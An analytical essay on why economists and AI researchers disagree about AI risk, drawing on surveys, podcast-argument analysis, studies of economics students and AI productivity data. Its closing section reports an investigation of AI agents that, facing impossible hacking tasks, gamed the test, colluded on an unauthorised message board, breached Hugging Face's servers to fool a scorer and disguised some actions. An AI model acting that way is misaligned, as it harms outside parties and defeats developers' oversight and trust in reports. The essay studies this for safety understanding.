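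The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in that opinion. Of the roughly two dozen people who knew the term well, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others, but with so few people that gap could easily be chance. There was a larger gap among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of them thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

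Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But worry about AI could just as well come first and lead people to read the research.

The seven safety researchers in the sample could also have produced much of the correlation. They know the terms because of their job, and many presumably took the job because they were worried. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.16, even with no relationship between familiarity and concern within either group.

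One part of the survey tested the direction of cause. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and they read for less than five minutes, so the trial rules out little more than a large immediate effect.

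The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had far more exposure to the arguments, and their median estimate of the risk hardly changed. Their scepticism did not depend on ignorance of those arguments, although the organisers had chosen them because they were sceptical.

Where experts work may also matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, who have broadly the same training. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or people who expect rapid progress may be keener to work at these companies.

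### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how people explain themselves in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features hours-long interviews with scientists, investors, writers and others. They first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third model compared their versions and wrote the final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated. The process produced 1,943 conclusions.

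Koçak and colleagues chose three debates for closer study: whether AI could destroy humanity, what it will do to jobs, and what it will do to human relationships. Within each debate, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if settling the others would not make it disappear. For two of the debates, the shares were:

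| Type of premise | Extinction: all premises | Extinction: root disagreements | Jobs: all premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. Speakers cited many facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed mostly about causes and what will happen next. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships, where speakers argued over whether a bond with an AI is real. However, that debate was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

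LeCun's argument is an example of a chain of reasoning about the speed of progress. He forecasts that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so engineers will be able to add guardrails as they go, starting with systems about as smart as a cat. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe by refining the design over decades. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

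The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling AI is effectively unsolvable. He expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. He argues that guaranteeing their safety would require people to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and to keep it bug-free for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever done this to his chain of reasoning. He also argues that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

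The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, four of which depended on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun argues from how engineers usually make things safe, while Yampolskiy argues from what nobody can rule out, so the contrast between typical-case and worst-case reasoning also divides computer scientists. Their conclusions may be less opposed than the coding implies, because a person can accept that nobody can guarantee safety and still consider the risk manageable, as most people who fly do.

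Across the extinction debate, the most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Some optimists answered that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. This disagreement resembles the division between agent and tool that Field found with a different method. But the most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Someone who pictures AI as an agent could accept that argument too.

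The categories do not fit every disagreement. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about extinction as untestable and self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how an AI could find security flaws and escape onto the internet. The models coded one root of this disagreement as factual and the other as causal, although the two men differ largely over what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about the grounds for a belief. Their results may therefore understate the role of standards of evidence, one of the alternatives to the training hypothesis.

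The method also relies heavily on the models' judgment, since 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against the models' summaries rather than the interviews. Language models' answers about AI risk also vary far less than people's. When Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 models, the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models that share a view of AI might fill the gaps in different speakers' arguments in similar ways.

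### Reasons given in public

People may also find their reasons after reaching a conclusion. Someone who has feared thinking machines since childhood can give an excellent argument about software bugs, and a reader of the transcript could not tell which came first. Koçak and colleagues say they analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that produced their opinions. A better test would be to change someone's mind about a premise and see whether the conclusion changes. If LeCun came to expect a sudden jump in capability but stayed just as calm about the risk, his expectation of gradual progress was probably not his real reason.

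Podcast guests are not a random sample of any profession, either. Only 16 of the 209 conclusions about extinction were neutral, perhaps because people with firm opinions get more invitations. A recent series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research has a similar problem. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found current and former employees of AI companies through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say, and that a disproportionate number came from safety teams. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

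Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, attendees put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

This kind of selection distorts how common each argument appears more than it distorts the arguments themselves. The economist Paul Krugman told Fridman that he did not see robots taking all our jobs. The transcript is good evidence of how Krugman reasons, but we need a survey or an experiment to learn whether other economists reason the same way.

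## Whether economics training itself changes judgments

Economics training may make people less worried about AI, or people who are less worried may be more likely to become economists. Byrnes makes the strongest case that training is responsible. He thinks anyone who has seen a film about robots will ask what the machines want and who has the weapons, and that an economics education trains people out of asking. When commenters pressed him, he narrowed the claim mainly to professional economists, including tenured professors who study automation, and wrote that people who took only an introductory course have probably forgotten it. He thinks these economists are so used to ordinary growth that when someone describes AI that would produce extraordinary growth, they conclude that such AI is impossible.

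### A market that never settles

Byrnes first argues that economists class AI as capital rather than labour. They expect demand for any one kind of machine to run out, because each extra machine is worth less than the last. AI that could do every job, including making more AIs, would be manufactured like a machine but could find new work as a person does. An economist who thinks of it as capital will therefore expect demand for it to run out sooner than it would.

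His second point, that the market for such AI would not settle, follows from the first. His earlier post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains it with supply and demand curves, and a numerical version shows what goes wrong. Suppose AI workers rent for p dollars an hour. Employers want D/p of them, where D measures how much useful work there is. Manufacturers supply S × p of them, where S measures how much capacity they have. Supply equals demand when

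p = √(D/S)

and the number of AI workers is then √(D × S). Suppose also that manufacturers add capacity whenever the price is above $5, the long-run cost of an AI worker, and that entrepreneurs find new work whenever the price is below $20.

| | Useful work (D) | Capacity (S) | Price per hour | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 10 | $10 | 100 |
| Only capacity grows, as with an ordinary machine | 1,000 | 40 | $5 | 200 |
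| Only useful work grows, as with human workers | 4,000 | 10 | $20 | 200 |
| Both quadruple in a year | 4,000 | 40 | $10 | 400 |
| Both quadruple every year for five years | 1,024,000 | 10,240 | $10 | 102,400 |

The price of an ordinary machine falls to $5, and manufacturers stop building factories. For human workers, the wage rises to $20 and growth stops because nobody can manufacture more people. At $10, an AI worker is worth both making and finding work for, so the supply and demand curves both keep moving to the right. The quantity therefore keeps growing, even though supply equals demand every year, as Byrnes's critics said it would.

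The slower of the two processes limits growth. If building factories takes longer than finding new work, the price rises to $20 and the number of AI workers grows only as fast as the number of factories. Critics therefore pointed to chips and electricity as constraints. Byrnes replied that AI needs no rare ingredient, since human brains run on sugar and oxygen, and that there is plenty of land for solar panels. This is a good reason to think growth could continue for a long time, but a weaker reason to think it would be fast.

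The price also limits what people competing with AI can charge. Byrnes guesses that an AI worker would eventually cost well under $0.10 an hour to run.

An economist can reach much the same conclusions as Byrnes with the usual tools. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. The economy automates every task that growth depends on, output then grows with the supply of computing power, and wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If economics training misleads people, it probably does so through their habits of thought, since the theory allows Byrnes's result.

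### Growth statistics and violence

Third, Byrnes argues that GDP can fail to reflect the effect of a cheap new technology, especially if regulation keeps everything else expensive. Suppose people spend 5% of their budget on AI services, which double in volume every year, and the rest on goods and services that grow by 1% a year. Total growth is about 6%. If AI services become so cheap that their share of spending drops to 1%, total growth falls to about 2%, even though their volume still doubles every year.

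One commenter replied that AI could transform the world only by transforming many industries, and that the change would then appear in real GDP. This is probably right if AI can also build houses and treat patients. Growth specialists already know the statistic's weakness. On a podcast by the research group Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". He added that new goods can make people more willing to sacrifice safety for consumption as they get richer, the opposite of what happens in Jones's models when γ is 2.

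The fourth point is that economics courses dwell on mutually beneficial trade and neglect "killing people and taking their stuff". Introductory courses spend much less time on economists' models of theft and war than on comparative advantage. Of the four habits, this one is the most directly relevant to catastrophe. It would also be easy to test by asking students, before and after a course, whether a much stronger party would trade with a weaker one or rob it.

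### Hardware and software

Growiec, the economics professor who calls himself a doomer, had objected to the division between capital and labour for years before Byrnes's post. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide the inputs to production differently:

Output = F(X, S)

X is hardware, which performs physical actions. It includes human muscle, machines and computer chips. S is software, which provides the instructions for those actions. It includes human thought and computer programs. Muscle and machines can replace each other, and so can thought and programs, but production always needs both hardware and software.

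Suppose a laboratory has enough robots to run 100 experiments a week but only enough scientists to plan ten. If it buys more robots, it still runs ten, but if it buys an AI that can plan experiments, it can run up to 100. The standard model counts both purchases as capital, which hides this difference.

Growiec and colleagues use the same distinction to criticise the common reassurance that new jobs have always replaced old ones. The Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle, and workers moved into jobs that required more thought, so it is little guide to what happens when machines replace thought. In American data for 1968–2019, they find that machines did a growing share of the physical work and programs a growing share of the information processing. Human skills and education still contributed most to growth, followed by digital software.

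In their main scenario, AI takes over all the necessary thinking, and software then grows as fast as computing power because copying it costs almost nothing. Economic growth speeds up roughly tenfold. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although Growiec's post *The Hardware-Software Framework* adds that this assumes a misaligned AI does not cause a catastrophe first.

The framework addresses half of Byrnes's complaint. It puts AI in the same category as human thought, so nobody using it would expect AI to have the same economic effects as an injection-moulding machine. But F still doesn't represent an AI's own aims, so an economist could adopt the framework without ever asking about motives.

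Growiec writes that his research on economic growth led him to AI, and that reading LessWrong posts helped convince him that future growth will most likely not benefit humanity. His economics training evidently didn't prevent him from reaching this conclusion, although he may be unusual.

He also offers an explanation that has little to do with economists' beliefs. In a comment on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay from early 2026, he wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar models and editors avoid risks, which makes papers on transformative AI very hard to publish, while small changes to established models are much easier. If he is right, economics journals will be more conventional than economists are, and anyone who infers economists' beliefs from their papers will overestimate the effect of training.

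### Doubts that other academics share

One reply to Byrnes was that economists differ from him mainly because, like most academics, they doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so. Byrnes answered that timing can't be the whole explanation. People routinely discuss the effects of climate change in 2050 or 2100, so anyone who really expected superintelligence within fifty years would treat it as a central fact about the future. His point about timing is fair, but it applies to sceptics in any field, and Byrnes himself says that many computer science professors are deeply mistaken about AI.

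A growing group of economists, including Restrepo, Growiec and Prettner, also studies transformative AI. Stanford held a class on the subject in the summer of 2025, mostly for graduate students.

The 2026 essay argues that even such work often depends on unstated assumptions, such as that only people consume goods or that AI will not reshape what people want. A sceptical reader asked for a model whose conclusions fail when those assumptions are dropped, and noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seem to hold without them. The essay's author named Acemoglu's estimate and Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. These examples are awkward for the training hypothesis because, even if training gave both men the same unstated assumptions, their forecasts differ. Acemoglu expects AI to do little for growth, while Trammell considers a world in which capital replaces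 labour altogether.

Byrnes eventually conceded that he might be wrong about why some economists think as they do. The anecdotes on both sides can't settle that question, and the closest controlled evidence comes from research on whether studying economics makes students selfish.

### What courses do to students

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Defecting paid $1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time, and other students 38.8%. Economics majors are more often men, who defect more. After adjusting for sex, age and the version of the game, the gap was about 17 percentage points, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% range roughly 2 to 32 points). When players could make unenforceable promises to cooperate, the gap almost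 disappeared, with economics majors defecting 28.6% of the time and other students 25.9%.

To look for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared younger and older students in the games without promises:

| Share of choices to defect | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First two years of college | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Last two years of college | 70.0% | 40.2% |

The gap is 20 points among the younger students and about 30 among the older ones, so at most a third of it appears during the degree. Some of that growth may not come from training, because the two groups are different people and students who dislike economics may have changed subjects in between.

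Their other test followed the same students through a semester. In September and again in December, students said how likely they were, and how likely other people were, to be honest about a billing error and a lost envelope containing $100. Answers moved towards dishonesty most in an economics class that stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less in another economics class taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and least in an astronomy class.

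This result fits the idea that course content matters, but it fits poorly with Byrnes's argument. Students who learn to expect selfishness from strangers should, if anything, be quicker to expect it from a powerful AI.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, replied that games and questionnaires are a poor guide to what people do. They left stamped, addressed envelopes with $10 in cash in classrooms. Economics students returned 56% of them and other students 31%. The sample was small, but the result casts doubt on how far the earlier findings carry over to ordinary life.

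Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used a larger record of real behaviour. From 1999 to 2002, the University of Washington asked students each term, during online registration, whether they wanted to give $3 to either of two groups (Bauman, The New York Times, 2011). About 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. About 10% of economics majors gave to the other group, which lobbied on tuition fees, compared with almost 15% of the others. Bauman and Rose tracked each student's courses and donations over time, which let them separate selection from indoctrination. Economics majors gave less because of who they were, and further courses did not change that, but students in other subjects gave less after they took economics.

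A 2011 Econlib post discussed the economist Steven Landsburg's objection that a student might refuse to fund a left-wing group for political reasons and still be generous. Bauman replied in *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* that economics students also gave less at the University of Zurich, where the money went to needy and foreign students. In that study, by Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier, about 62% of economics students gave to at least one fund, compared with 69% of other students. The difference already existed when students arrived, and it came from those studying business economics.

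The clearest recent test, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024), found no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on how selfish they expected others to be, whatever the economics course covered. The researchers surveyed 207 of the 295 students in four intermediate microeconomics courses and a nutrition course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, at the start and end of a semester. The students played games for money and guessed what others would do. The researchers compared the changes in the economics classes with the change in the nutrition class, so that differences between the classes at the start would not affect the result.

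*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) found that, before the course began, the economics students were already slightly less generous and slightly further to the right, and had a "vastly more favourable opinion of markets". The difference in opinion of markets is the most relevant support for the selection explanation here, because someone who already trusts markets may find it easy to believe that competition will keep AI in check.

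Chen and colleagues came closer to a random experiment in 2021 by using cutoffs in Chinese college admissions, where students just above and just below the line are otherwise very similar. They found no difference in social preferences between economics students and others.

The evidence is mixed. Ifcher and Zarghamee point out that a course brings new classmates and professors as well as new ideas, so researchers cannot tell which of them had an effect. In their own experiment, people randomly assigned to a short lesson on self-interest and strategy then played more selfishly. A lesson can evidently change behaviour for an hour, but it is less clear whether the change lasts. Students at Amherst showed no such change after a semester of economics.

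All these studies measure cooperation, generosity or political values, not what students expect from technology. A student could finish a course as generous as before and still have learned to think of machines as tools. Studying students over one semester is also a poor way to test Byrnes's narrower claim about people who have spent their careers in economics.

### The precedent of climate damage

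Economists have disagreed greatly with other specialists about at least one unprecedented danger. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much output the world would lose to global warming. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the median estimate was a loss of 1.9% and the mean was 3.6%. For 6°C by the same date, the median was 5.5% and the mean was 10.4%.

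The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists. With so few respondents, one or two very worried scientists could account for much of that ratio. The respondents' comments still suggest a real difference in approach. One thought that economies adapt so well that most of the scenarios would cost essentially nothing. A scientist who declined to give figures marvelled that economists could estimate economic losses from a single global temperature.

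Economists' estimates of climate damage have since risen. In *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan surveyed 738 economists who had published on the climate. The economists' median estimate was that 3°C of warming by 2075 would cost 5% of world output, more than twice the median from Nordhaus's mixed panel for a similar amount of warming. About a third of those invited replied, and the most worried may have been more likely to reply. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that economics training fixes people's expectations for life.

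Robert Pindyck surveyed economists and climate scientists for *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). He asked how likely climate change was to cause extreme losses, such as a fall of 20% or more in output, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. From their answers he calculated the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide, which averaged $200 or more, or $80–100 once he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers. Climate scientists' answers implied more damage than economists' did, but by far less than a factor of twenty. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed but not closed, though neither survey put Nordhaus's questions to both groups again, so the size of the change is unknown.

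The climate debate most resembles the AI debate in the reasons people gave for their views. Economists who expected little climate damage pointed to adaptation and to how little of a rich country's output depends on the weather, much as economists discussing AI now point to slow adoption and weak links. Natural scientists thought about what might happen to the natural systems the economy depends on. Economists could also reach the scientists' level of concern with their own tools, as Weitzman did with his argument about fat tails.

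Recent surveys of AI find only small differences between professions, whereas Nordhaus's climate survey found a large one. The AI surveys have groups several times larger than his, so a twentyfold gap would be obvious. Expertise is also divided differently. Climate scientists could give economists a temperature and a date, and the economists had only to estimate the economic damage. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how likely a system is to escape control, so an economist estimating the damage also has to judge the technology.

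Climate economists could also revise their estimates as data accumulated on how heat affects harvests and output. If an AI catastrophe gave little warning, economists who had underestimated it would not have that chance.

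## Observed AI systems at work and beyond their instructions

Economists and AI theorists can check some of their assumptions without waiting for a catastrophe. By late 2026 there were several years of records on what people produce with AI, and at least one detailed account of AI agents doing something nobody had asked for. Most of the good evidence on output comes from software, where people adopted AI early and nearly every step of the work is timestamped.

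### From code to finished software

Programmers write lines of code in files. A commit is a saved batch of changes. Programmers open a pull request to ask colleagues to check their changes and accept them into a project. A release is a version that users can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, since many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. About six months after adoption, output had risen by these amounts:

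| | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents that work alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Coding activity is usually said to have risen by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the figure for releases excludes agents that work alone. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is still far more than releases.

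Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with weak links. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as reviewing. They fit it to the autocomplete figures and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, lower than most of the values in the growth models. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor A and people work no more than before, the stage's own output rises by a factor of

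(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With unlimited code, the first term would vanish and the number of files would rise by 59%, but after four more stages releases would rise by only 9%. Autocomplete little more than tripled the code and raised releases by about as much (10%), so on this model even a perfect autocomplete would have added almost nothing further. Agents raised releases more because they also take over some of the later stages.

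Developers chose when to adopt these tools and might have done so just as they were getting busier. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents, so this timing probably explains only a small part of the result.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but use did not rise with it. The total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. This may be because the extra apps are bad or because people have no more time for apps than before, but the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

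Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies should respond to a bottleneck by making teams smaller and putting more effort into the later stages, as the analysts in the laboratory example did when they moved to the bench. The 30% therefore partly reflects how little firms had reorganised by early 2026.

### A company that asked for twice as much

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that did try to reorganise. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their accepted pull requests within a year, and paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

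The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. After controlling for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI. Two other methods put the average gain at only 14–18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level, although these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

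This evidence is mixed on whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Programmers adopted it quickly. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers used AI every day. The gains then took months rather than decades to appear. But the company was close to a best case, as He and colleagues stress. The gain in code repositories created before 2022 was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, and most large firms have a lot of old code. Pull requests are also a measure of activity, and nobody measured what the additional ones were worth to customers.

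The company dealt with its bottleneck by relying more on automated review, which matters for the other half of the debate. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that figure would not show slower damage.

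An economist can read this as a weak link giving way, while someone who worries about agents will notice that it gave way because people stopped checking. In the earlier example, the laboratory AI leaves the neighbouring cluster alone only if the engineers are likely enough to catch it. Competition gives companies a reason to reduce that chance, unless automated reviewers catch such behaviour as well as people do.

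### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread displacement of workers by AI in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. The exception is people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 16%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

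The 19% gap is not a count of lost jobs, since it would also appear if employment in the exposed occupations had stayed level while employment in the others grew by 23%. It is also uncertain whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared, even though the researchers had tried to control for other shocks. The main difficulty is timing. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in America and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. By then, American interest rates had been rising since March, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back.

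However, an interest-rate shock in 2022 does not obviously explain why the gap has widened steadily over the past year as the tools improved. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

National productivity figures are also inconclusive. The blogger aleximas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed this view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data.

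### Why this says little about AI that could do everything

These findings support economists who expect modest effects from AI that does some of the work, but they don't justify extending that forecast to AI that does all of it. The 9% limit on releases applies only because people still do part of the work at every later stage. Demirer and colleagues also model full automation, and a stage that needs no human has no such limit.

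At an elasticity of 0.25, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula multiplies output by about 2.5 when AI takes over half of all tasks, and by about 22 when it takes over 90% of them. At the halfway point, no one could tell from the output figures whether the rest of the automation was two years away or fifty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

None of these studies covers what an AI agent does when it cannot complete its task. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. This was impossible for many of the targets, which the test's designers estimated at 30–40% of the total.

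*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found traces of others while looking for a way to cheat, and one set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack that breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

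The agents divided the work much as a firm would. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. They developed conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop, although these sometimes broke down into conflict. A few agents recruited others that had nearly used up their computing budget, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances but might teach the group something.

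The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. They believed that the test's automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which the scorer did not actually perform.

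The recorded reasoning of the agents that joined the attack shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the cheating research to help everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing took part, though at least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, only about 2% attacked anybody, mostly because few found the board.

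### How far the incident supports the theory

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal by means that nobody requested and that the agents describe as wrong. It resembles instrumental convergence, since agents with different targets sought the same access and information. But the resemblance is partly due to the test's design, because the same scorer graded all of them.

It also shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their developer's wishes, which counts against relying on AIs to keep each other in check. However, about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Agents from rival companies with opposed goals might cooperate much less. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have been overusing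 a skill that OpenAI wanted them to have.

Decision theory's standard model, with one chooser and one utility function, fits these agents only loosely. It predicts that an agent that cared only about its own score would not risk that score for strangers. Some agents had nothing to lose, as a recruiter reminded one of them, but others had scores at stake. It might be more accurate to treat the whole board as the agent, or to use economists' research on why people in organisations cooperate.

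The agents showed little sign of stable long-term aims. Their goal came with the task, and each agent's part in the attack ended when its run did. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the tendency recurred, but this does not show that a plan carried over from one run to the next.

The agents also did not show that they could defeat human institutions. They breached one company but found little there that helped them. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to how little the agents had found and to the fact that many runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, had ended. It is therefore unclear how hard it would have been to stop the agents if they had kept running.

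The investigators acknowledge several weaknesses in their work. They had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They cannot rule out that it misled them about an attack that other copies of it had taken part in. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also disguised some of their actions, apparently as a small test of how to fool the scorer.

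### What would count against each view

The two records do not conflict, because productivity studies average over many tasks, while investigations cover a few that went wrong. Suppose companies run a million agent tasks a day, which together raise national output by 1%, and one task in 100,000 turns into an attack on an outsider. There would be ten attacks a day, and the statistics would still show a gain of about 1%. Someone who read only one of the records could see AI as useful equipment or as a menace, depending on which one it was, without having a fact wrong.

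A forecast of modest effects would be in doubt if releases and their use began to rise as fast as code does while firms put less human work into the later stages. That would not refute the treatment of AI as capital, which also allows for explosive growth. Refuting it would require evidence about control, such as audits showing that a substantial and growing share of AI computing went to purposes no owner or customer had chosen, even after the owners tried to stop it. The July attack was a small and brief case of such use.

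The view of AI as a dangerous agent would lose support if more capable models behaved better in the same situation. A developer could repeat the July test with impossible tasks and an open opportunity to cheat, and see whether nearly all the agents reported that they could not do the task. A model might behave well because it recognised the test, so records of long unsupervised jobs for real customers would be more convincing. People who hold this view would need to say in advance which records they would accept, because no observation could change their minds if they treated all good behaviour as possible concealment.
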